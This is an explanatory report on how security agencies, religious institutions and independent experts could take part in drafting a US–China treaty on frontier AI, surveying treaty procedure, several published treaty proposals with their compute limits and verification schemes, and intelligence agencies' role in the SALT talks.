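# Security agencies, religious institutions and independent experts in the drafting of an AI treaty

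## How a treaty is drafted and who can take part

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Diplomats and government lawyers write most of the text, and governments decide whether to accept it, but scientists, intelligence officers and churches have also helped shape some treaties. Several campaigners and researchers now want the United States and China to lead a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Some of them want groups besides diplomats to help shape it, including independent experts, religious institutions and the two countries' security agencies. Security agencies are state bodies for intelligence, code-breaking or defence, such as the US National Security Agency and China's Ministry of State Security.

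As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI. Talks between Washington and Beijing have not produced one, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not limit how powerful a system may become. In November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that five years of talks on AI safety had brought no progress (*Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington planned to press the G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. China, by contrast, is not opposed to oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times (*Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

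The three groups differ in legal standing. Every state can conclude treaties under Article 6 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies how states make and interpret them. A security agency has no such capacity of its own. It is part of a government and contributes to that government's position, usually out of public view. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, can sign treaties in its own name and holds observer status at the United Nations. It is one of the "other subjects of international law" whose agreements with states keep their legal force under Article 3. A council of churches or a professor of computer science has no comparable standing and can take part only where states allow it.

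### From first talks to entry into force

Treaty talks begin when governments agree to hold them. The Vienna Convention, which sets the rules for treaties, is an example. On 5 December 1966 the UN General Assembly resolved to convene a conference on those rules, with sessions in 1968 and 1969, according to the United Nations' procedural history (2008).

Outsiders can take part most easily at this agenda-setting stage, since nobody needs permission to ask for a treaty. The legal research institute LawAI recorded that Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI, and that The Elders, a group of former politicians, asked for one that would create an AI safety agency. The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence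 race*, Aguirre (2026), writing for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

People disagree about how much such calls achieve without a draft attached. LawAI objected that the early ones gave no detail on how a regime would work or which activities it would control. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that governments can first agree that they need a treaty and settle the terms later, as members of the World Health Organization did in 2021 when they committed themselves to a pandemic agreement. But the same essay describes it as a failing that preventing pandemics was not among the problems the agreement was meant to fix. An outsider who leaves the details to governments may be giving up the part that matters most. Chatham House, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026),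 warned that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, and a crisis would leave little time for drafting from scratch.

Experts have more room to contribute during the technical groundwork. The delegates in Vienna worked from draft articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal specialists, had already adopted. According to the United Nations record of the conference, Sir Humphrey Waldock, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, then took part as Expert Consultant. He could advise on the draft, but only states could vote.

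A literature review, *International AI Institutions*, distinguishes two kinds of body that prepare for a treaty. A scientific body, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, establishes what researchers know and leaves the response to others. A political body gives governments a place to look for compromises and can help them open formal negotiations. The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI kept to the scientific role in July 2026. They declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

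Security agencies can also do groundwork, with access that academics rarely have. A US executive order of June 2026 made the National Security Agency one of three bodies leading a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release.

Once negotiation of the text starts, only the negotiating parties can propose wording, block it and vote on it. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their state automatically. Most other people need "full powers", a document in which the state names the person who will act for it. A state can also accredit representatives to a conference, who may then adopt the text there without this document. The article does not require either kind of representative to be a diplomat, so a government may send a physicist, a general or a bishop.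 If someone acts without authority, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

People without a vote can still contribute wording to a treaty. A recent example is the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. A "group of governmental experts" has led the work since 2017, though its delegates speak for governments and are not independent experts. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, keeps a "rolling text" that he updates as delegations read through it. The group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a phrase.

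In 2025 states negotiating over autonomous weapons disagreed about whether to keep the word "lethal". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. Most states wanted it removed, and some warned that it would create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects. As a compromise, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested adding text to make clear that a weapon is not excluded just because its effects are not lethal. The proposal won wide support, and Israel and the United States initially backed it, but it did not resolve the larger disagreement over whether new rules on these weapons are needed.

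Officials sometimes leave the drafting entirely to outsiders when a text creates no new obligations. Independent experts appointed by the European AI Office drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models after a year of consultation. The code is voluntary, and legislators had already set the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act. Even so, not every company accepted it. Bruun and colleagues report that most major AI companies had signed by January 2026, but Meta had refused, xAI had endorsed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had endorsed any of it.

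Governments can also draft a treaty in two rounds. Villalobos and Maas (2024) explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that states in a framework convention accept general duties first and specify them later in protocols. States did this for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. This gives experts a second chance to take part, when states draft the specific obligations.

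Adoption fixes the final wording. It takes the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Vienna text passed on 22 May 1969 with 79 votes in favour, according to the American Society of International Law's publication of the *Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969)*. In a treaty between two states, each side has a veto. A negotiation between only the US and China would also have no seats for observers unless both governments chose to provide some. Without such seats, outsiders could take part only through the delegations, mediation, or unofficial dialogue, in which non-officials from rival states talk and pass their results to governments.

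Signature comes next, but most major treaties do not bind a state until it ratifies them. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature subject to ratification as an expression of willingness to continue the treaty-making process, which also obliges the signatory to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any necessary laws, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. In the United States, approval requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

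Outsiders take part again at this stage as witnesses and lobbyists. An intelligence chief can tell senators whether the country could detect cheating, and bishops or scientists can reassure or alarm voters. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or it is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. A clause that an outsider fought for can therefore be in the final treaty but not apply to the country it was aimed at.

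A treaty enters into force under the rule its negotiators wrote into the text or, if they wrote none, once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Multilateral treaties commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require that a certain category of states be among them. An AI treaty could, for example, require ratification by both the United States and China, which would give each a second veto. The Vienna Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months.

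### Monitoring and verification

Once a treaty is in force, its parties have to worry about cheating. Monitoring means collecting facts about what another state is doing. Verification means judging from those facts whether the state is keeping the agreement. For example, monitoring might produce a satellite image of a new data centre, but the image alone may not be enough to verify whether the centre holds more chips than the treaty allows.

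Security agencies do much of the monitoring with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, listening posts and sensors operating from outside the other state's territory. Independent experts can devise methods of measurement or serve as inspectors. Deciding that another country has violated a treaty is a political as well as a technical judgment, and governments tend to make it themselves.

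*Treaty-Following AI* lists intrusive monitoring among the hurdles that agreements on advanced AI would face, even if states negotiated them in good faith. The closer inspectors get to a country's AI systems, the more of its secrets they may learn. A security agency therefore has two reasons to comment on the monitoring clauses while they are being drafted, since it would have to watch the other side and protect its own country's secrets.

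### The positions open to outsiders

Someone from outside the diplomatic service can enter the process in several capacities, with very different rights.

| Position | What it allows | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating party | Proposing, blocking and voting on text | A state, or the Holy See where a conference admits it as a full participant |
| Member of a national delegation | Shaping one state's position from inside, under its instructions | An intelligence officer, a scientist, a cleric |
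| Observer | Attending and often speaking, without a vote | The Holy See at the UN, a faith group or charity with accreditation |
| Member of an expert group | Supplying findings or draft wording, which states may ignore | An independent expert |
| Mediator | Carrying messages or proposing terms, for as long as the parties accept it | The Holy See, or another outsider whom both sides trust |
| Outside campaigner | Pressing governments and the public, with no right to enter the room | Anyone |

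Rank in this table is a poor guide to influence. The Red Cross had no vote but offered the weapons negotiators a sentence they could use, while a scientist in a delegation may sit silently behind a minister for the whole conference. An independent expert gives a personal judgement and takes no instructions from a government or an AI company, so a specialist who joins a delegation and follows its instructions gains access but is no longer independent.

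### Legitimacy

Including outsiders in the drafting may make people more willing to accept a treaty, even if the outsiders have little effect on its wording. This is a question of legitimacy, which has two senses. Normative legitimacy is the right of a rule or body to be obeyed, and sociological legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. A fair treaty can lack sociological legitimacy if the public thinks that two governments arranged it between themselves in private.

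Input legitimacy is acceptance based on who took part. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a claim to it because its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, brought all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society. Including these groups also brought in different priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

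Process legitimacy depends on how the participants reached their decisions. A state that loses a two-thirds vote under rules it accepted beforehand has less to complain about than one that receives a finished text. Output legitimacy depends on how well the result works, and the complaint that a pandemic agreement does little to prevent pandemics challenges this kind of legitimacy. The three kinds can conflict. Two AI powers negotiating in secret might produce a stricter treaty than 193 states could, but the other 191 would have had no say in it.

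Three questions therefore apply to every case in which a security agency, a religious institution or an independent expert was involved. The first is who took part and in what position. The second is what they changed in the text. A binding limit counts for more than a line in the preamble, though the preamble has some legal use because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention makes it part of the context for interpreting the rest. The third is how their presence affected the agreement's acceptance by the governments that had to ratify it and the people who had to live under it.

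## Published proposals for an AI treaty and the roles they assign

Researchers and campaigners who have published proposals for a treaty on frontier AI disagree about who should write and run it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which puts the United States and China in charge. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small Italian campaign group, also wants the two countries to lead but hopes the Vatican will help them. Finke (2026) asks in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* how such an agreement should end. Bayer (2025) argues in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* for a wider organisation that would also admit companies and civil society.

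| Proposal | Who decides | Security agencies | Independent experts | Religious institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China, by consensus | Gather evidence for their governments | Review the draft | No role |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | The US and China; in an earlier version, an assembly of states | Contacts and advisers of the campaign | Advisers of the campaign | Possible co-leadership by the Vatican |
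| Finke | NATO members and China | No role | Could advise on when to relax the limits | No role |
| Bayer | Governments, together with other members | No role | Members, through research institutions | Not named |

### A draft that puts two governments in charge

Scher and the three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft, published in November 2025, has 15 articles, each with a commentary, and borrows some of its wording from arms control treaties. They describe the numbers in it as guesses, and expect governments to negotiate the real text and relevant experts to review it.

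An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act by consensus, so either country could block any decision. The council could add members or invite other parties to its debates. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them, and an amendment would take effect once the council's members agreed on it. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. The proposal relies on the two powers' influence and the benefits of membership to bring in nearly all other countries, with sanctions for those that still hold out. This gives the agreement little input legitimacy, since two countries could rewrite rules that apply to almost every country.

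A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The council appoints the body's Director-General for four years and can recall them early. In an emergency, the Director-General can change a technical limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. No other provision gives technical specialists as much independent power.

The draft limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than some developers were already using in 2025. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the training code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing.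 Smaller runs need no approval. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A limit on computation alone would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. Their proposal would therefore also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or allow training outside monitored sites. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Its members would represent the governments that are party to the treaty, rather than serve as independent experts.

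### Who can see what

Much of the evidence would come from intelligence services. Under Article X, each party would have to use its own national technical means and not interfere with those of others. The technical body would have no intelligence service of its own. It would collect what the parties send and pass everything it holds, unfiltered, to the United States and China.

Any party could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

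Inspectors are best placed to count new AI chips, because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them. China has a growing supply chain, which would need inspectors too. Chips that have already left the factory are harder to count. Sales records account for many of them, but Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China. Police and intelligence services have the best chance of finding those. Outside scientists could help by designing tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to take another two to five years.

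Large data centres are visible from space. They cover a lot of ground, give off heat and need heavy power lines, which show up even on publicly available satellite images. An intelligence service has the best view, but an outside researcher can find many of the biggest sites without any secret information. Smaller sites are a different matter. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a facility they have declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in an ordinary building. The authors rated how useful each method would be to foreign verifiers looking for clusters of different sizes:

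| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit | Satellites and aircraft | Inspections | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1 day | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
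| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

The 1,000-chip cluster is the most worrying case in the table. It could reach the banned amount of training in less than two weeks, and satellites cannot reliably find a cluster of that size. Inspectors inside the building would recognise it at once, but someone would first have to tell them which building to visit.

Inspectors are also best placed to monitor large training runs. A data centre's power use, heat and network traffic give outsiders some clues about what its chips are doing, but according to the paper, these do not provide enough assurance. It calls for people on site, along with cameras and measuring equipment. Outside scientists could devise the tests. One method is to rerun declared work and check that the results match. Another is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough to run a finished model but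 too slow to train a new one with 2025 algorithms.

Monitoring what finished models do would be harder, and the draft proposes less for it. Its assessment in August 2025 was that existing models could not do enough research by themselves to bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved a great deal since then, so negotiators could not adopt that assessment unchanged.

The top AI researchers are few enough to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The draft provides for interviews of researchers by the United States and China, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. An intelligence service can find out who has moved to a military laboratory, but it needs a specialist to judge whether the work there is forbidden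 research or a permitted medical application. A small team using ordinary computers and a new approach to AI might go undetected unless a colleague reports it.

Security agencies would also have their own secrets to protect. Some run data centres that exceed the 16-chip limit for purposes unrelated to AI. The draft lets the technical body use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access at these sites, but concedes that other parties may think this unfair.

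Article XII lets a state sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI hardware as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence. This makes the quality of the intelligence even more important. The council reviews each action, but the draft does not require an independent expert to check the evidence before the attack.

Some security specialists reject the whole approach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argued in July that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. Scher and colleagues assume that the two sides will distrust each other, so each would run its own verification. But the think tank's objection is hard to dismiss for small clusters and for sites where China could veto an inspection.

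### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

The Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition that his Trustless Computing Association launched in July 2024 with an *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*. The coalition is named after the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The plan would have placed dangerous nuclear research, weapons, facilities and supply chains under international control. It failed, and the coalition's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* attributes the failure to the five veto-holding members of the UN Security Council.

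Guerreschi's first proposal aimed to avoid vetoes. In June 2024, in *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, his group proposed that an assembly of states write the treaty, much as a convention wrote the US constitution in 1787. Votes would initially depend on population and GDP. The first seven states and AI companies to join would agree on the opening rules, and the United States and China could join later. To attract members, the group proposed a shared AI laboratory costing more than $15 billion.

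At that time the campaigners distrusted both superpowers and their security agencies. Their *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* warned that a few states and their agencies were on course to control AI as they had controlled nuclear and biological weapons. The campaigners thought this would fail to make AI safe and would concentrate unaccountable power. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* added that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, because other states would refuse to comply with strict bans they had not helped to write.

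By the end of 2025 the coalition had stopped courting states in general and begun trying to persuade about a dozen people who might influence President Trump. They have included Vice President JD Vance, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Pope Leo XIV and Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence. Guerreschi now argues that a perfect treaty among a hundred states would not matter without the United States and China, and that Trump is the one who needs persuading because President Xi has already called for global governance of AI. The group's earlier worry about other states still applies to a treaty that two leaders settle between themselves.

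The coalition also seeks support from other security officials. Its advisers include a former chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency. The coalition reported 18 meetings with people from the national security establishment during a US tour in October 2025, although Guerreschi elsewhere counted eight national security contacts and four intelligence officials. Both figures refer to personal contacts, not endorsements by an agency.

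The Vatican has a larger part in the plan. In March 2026 the coalition drafted a programme for a symposium in Rome, *The ASI Race*, tentatively scheduled for 18 June. One session was to discuss whether religious institutions should have "a structural role in AI treaty-making — not just a moral voice", and another whether the Vatican could help lead the process. A third was to bring together diplomacy, academia, Catholic social teaching and national security. The programme does not define a structural role, which could mean a vote, an observer's seat or work as a mediator. The coalition's later progress reports do not describe the symposium. They describe a roundtable in Washington in September, which the coalition has since turned into private consultations.

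When Guerreschi appealed for money and introductions online, some readers doubted the strategy. One argued that AI companies could outspend any campaign for Trump's favour, and that it would be more useful to help remove him from office. Guerreschi replied that removal was very unlikely and that a treaty was in Trump's own interest. The reader objected that the coalition kept treating evidence against a deal as a reason to expect one. It took Trump's low approval ratings as a sign that he needed a historic success, for example, when the reader thought they could just as well predict more of the same decisions. Guerreschi answered that people close to Trump could still persuade him, if only by appealing to his vanity.

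Another reader liked the idea and planned to donate, but wondered whether the campaigners were too odd and too poorly connected to persuade powerful people. Guerreschi pointed to his wealthy upbringing, his contacts at the Vatican and the US tour, which included more than 85 meetings when he had expected 15 to 20. Those meetings show that the group can get appointments, mostly with staff, but they are not evidence that anyone close to Trump has taken up the treaty.

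### Who decides when the limits end

Finke starts from a limit on training like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, but assumes that the NATO countries and China have all signed. Finke compares the exit clauses of earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

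Governments could fill this gap by appointing a council of independent AI safety experts and relaxing the limits only when it approved. Finke warns that the council might weigh the dangers differently from a government, for instance by worrying more about rogue AI than about mass unemployment. It might also be more or less cautious than the governments as a group. States that foresaw such disagreements might refuse to join, because they would be handing outsiders a decision about their own economies. Asking the council narrower questions would avoid some of these problems. It could judge, for example, whether researchers had built a capable system that skilled testers could not trick into producing harmful output.

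Finke recommends giving a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Experts would influence the wording by writing the first version, but states would make the final decision.

A state could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre had taken about four months, and signatories would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves.

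Others doubt that the two governments are ready for such commitments. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings argued in July 2026 for regular contact between technical experts in government agencies instead of an arms control negotiation. These experts would be officials, not independent experts. The Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, warned that even willing leaders may achieve little without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up on agreements.

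### A broader membership, without the churches

Bayer, a professor of media law and international law in Budapest, proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation whose members would include states, major AI companies, research institutions that work on AI safety, and civil society groups. Governments could veto its basic ethical standards. Bayer would include companies because they control the technology and already lobby governments, and she would rather they lobby openly. She wants the European Union to start the organisation.

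Bayer would begin with a single aim, preventing a global catastrophe from AI, so that rival states would join. She would leave out every value that some states reject, including human rights, and points to engineering standards bodies that cooperate well without discussing values. Security agencies have no part in her plan. Its main control would be a central register of the software interfaces that connect advanced AI systems to other programs, and member states would enforce the rules.

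Bayer does not mention religious institutions, though a faith group might qualify as civil society. She wants to keep disputed values out of the treaty, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to a reason for excluding religious institutions, but she does not apply it to them. It would not justify excluding them anyway, since a church can support preventing a catastrophe without asking for its doctrine in the treaty.

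Neither Scher and colleagues nor Finke gives religious institutions a role or explains their absence. This may be because both proposals deal mainly with how states can trust a limit on computation, and churches have no satellites or chip inspectors to contribute. The Holy See could probably still join Scher and colleagues' agreement as an ordinary party, but its only formal say over the text would be the right to recommend amendments, which the United States and China could ignore.

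## Intelligence agencies in arms control: the SALT treaties and the inspections in Iraq

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each party would monitor the others with its own satellites and sensors and would not interfere with theirs. This arrangement goes back to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons between 1969 and 1979. The limits the treaties could set depended largely on what each side's intelligence services could see. In the 1990s, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq also relied on national intelligence agencies, and American agencies used the inspections as cover for their own spying.

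### What satellites could count

The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union refused to admit them on terms the Americans thought useful. Reconnaissance satellites offered a way to monitor Soviet weapons without inspectors, as the CIA's director, Richard Helms, explained in *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, a secret address to the National War College in October 1971. The United States would agree only to limits that it could monitor on its own, and the Soviet negotiators did not contest this. American officials therefore worked out which limits on each type of weapon they could check from outside Soviet territory, and combined those limits into possible treaties.

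Missile silos were large and stayed in one place, so analysts could count them in satellite photographs. But nobody could tell from 100 miles up how many warheads a missile carried, and warheads stored in bunkers were even harder to count. The problem was most serious for MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Helms thought a ban on all flight tests might let a treaty cover such features by freezing the technology at its current level. The Soviets, who believed they were behind, were unwilling to give up testing.

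Missiles on mobile launchers were an intermediate case. The CIA expected to notice if the Soviet Union built them, but only after a year or so, and it could estimate their number only roughly. Negotiators could include them in an overall total and accept the uncertainty, or ban them altogether. Helms considered a complete ban verifiable. He argued that the United States would detect a large force, and that a handful of hidden missiles would not be worth the risk to the Soviet Union of wrecking the agreement.

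The two countries signed their first agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves. Article I of the Interim Agreement, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed, land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. A satellite could check this limit, but a country could still put more warheads on the missiles it had.

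Article V protected the satellites. Under the text in *SALT I* (1972), each party would use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The ABM Treaty contains the same undertakings, according to a State Department account, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

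The clause does not mention satellites. Seven months earlier, Helms had predicted its wording almost exactly and explained why both sides would want such a vague phrase. The Soviet Union had launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States in 1970, but it did not want to agree openly to anything that looked like a breach of its territorial sovereignty. The CIA wanted to keep the details of its own satellites secret.

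The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, according to the fuller text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof, for example, could keep the roof. Either government could raise doubts about the other's conduct in a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides met in private.

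### Who knew what at the talks

Helms sat on the Verification Panel, the committee that prepared options for the American position. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, chaired it, and the other members came from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the government's arms control agency. The CIA also sent three people to the talks in Helsinki and Vienna. The most senior advised the delegation but was not a delegate, because Helms wanted to keep intelligence separate from policy.

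The SALT negotiators needed definitions. Officials in Washington agreed that the talks should cover strategic bombers, but not on what a strategic bomber was, how far it had to fly, or from where. CIA officers knew the Soviet weapons well, so they helped to write a glossary, work that Richard Helms, then the agency's director, called "next door to drafting treaty language". The second agreement, SALT II, includes definitions of this kind. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists as *SALT II Treaty*, a land-based missile counts as intercontinental if its range exceeds 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union.

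Edward Rowny, an Army general, represented the military in the U.S. delegation for most of the SALT II talks. According to his account in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Kissinger needed Senator Henry Jackson's support to get the ABM Treaty ratified, and in return Jackson, who lacked confidence in the previous military representative, got to choose the replacement. Rowny was both a negotiator and the Joint Chiefs' principal adviser on the talks. In December 1977 he warned the Chiefs that the emerging treaty would not be in the national interest.

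Civilians on the Soviet delegation knew little about their own country's forces. According to Helms, only a few Soviet delegates had access to facts about Soviet weapons that every American delegate knew. When the chief American negotiator described some Soviet missiles in detail, several Soviet delegates raised their eyebrows and took notes. In *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, Allison (1974) describes a session where the head of the Soviet delegation, a deputy foreign minister, confused the huge Soviet SS-9 missile with the much smaller American Minuteman. General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him, then asked an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, since such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

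Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the talks, described the Soviet approach at a conference of former officials in 1994. In the transcript that Savranskaya and Welch (1994) prepared, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, he says that the Soviet side never offered a figure for its own nuclear arms, but waited for the Americans to propose numbers and then accepted or adjusted them. In another part of the transcript, from the National Security Archive, Dobrynin explains that he did not know the Russian names of Soviet weapons. In his telegrams to Moscow he called one Soviet bomber by its Western name, Backfire. He once asked the foreign minister why diplomats could not visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were negotiating about, and learned that the bombers were top secret.

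### The listening posts in Iran

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty covered some of the features that Helms had considered so hard to monitor, and its negotiators found an indirect way to limit MIRVs. Once a country had tested a missile with several warheads, every launcher of the same design counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever was inside it. According to a 1979 press article in the CIA Reading Room, American satellites photographed the launcher before a test, and radar and radio receivers then tracked the missile's manoeuvres.

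The treaty also allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental missile. According to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979), an existing missile became a "new" one if a key characteristic such as its length, diameter or launch weight changed by more than 5%. To enforce that limit, the United States had to measure Soviet missiles from a great distance. Much of the evidence came from telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test.

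The Soviet Union had begun sending some of its telemetry in code. The United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the coding stopped for a time before resuming, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report in the CIA Reading Room. Rowny wanted SALT II to ban coding outright, but in December 1978 the Americans accepted a rule that protected only data relevant to the treaty's provisions. Rowny called this a "Catch 22" because the Soviets would not include what the Americans wanted to measure in those provisions.

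Early in 1979 the new government in Iran closed two CIA listening posts near the Soviet border. The posts had tracked Soviet test missiles at low altitudes better than the older, more distant stations in Turkey could. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, said the loss had impaired the American ability to detect violations, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed a leaked CIA estimate that making up for the loss completely could take up to five years, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

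Brown still thought that the United States could verify the treaty. He told senators that developing a missile took about a decade and 20 to 30 test flights, and that he found it inconceivable that the Soviet Union could do this unnoticed. John Glenn, a senator and former astronaut who had spent hundreds of hours on the subject, was not satisfied. He considered attaching reservations to the Senate's approval that would have urged Moscow not to encrypt its telemetry, required the administration to tell Congress when it complained of cheating, and required the Soviet Union to announce all its missile tests in advance. State Department aides expected Moscow to refuse the advance notice, so the loss of two listening posts could have reopened negotiations on a treaty that both leaders had signed.

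In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Principal Findings* on how well American intelligence could check Soviet compliance with SALT II. It found that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence and most of the limits on the quality of weapons with high to moderate confidence, but some provisions only with low confidence. The committee still concluded that the treaty would make monitoring easier, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked.

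The committee also recalled that SALT I was supposed to stop either side from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviet Union fitted the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged silos built for the SS-11. American intelligence had not expected this. Satellites could confirm that the number of silos had stayed within the limit, but could not show how much more destructive the missiles inside might become.

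The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed SALT II as a useful but modest step, which gave Carter some protection against the charge that the treaty was weak. Political scientists have since run experiments on how much such endorsements by hawks matter. According to his *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny believed that the chiefs had given in to White House pressure, and he retired rather than support the treaty. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its decision, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Nobody can therefore say whether doubts about monitoring alone would have defeated it.

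### Borrowed spies in Iraq

The inspections in Iraq began as a condition of peace after the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere, far more access than any SALT negotiator had obtained.

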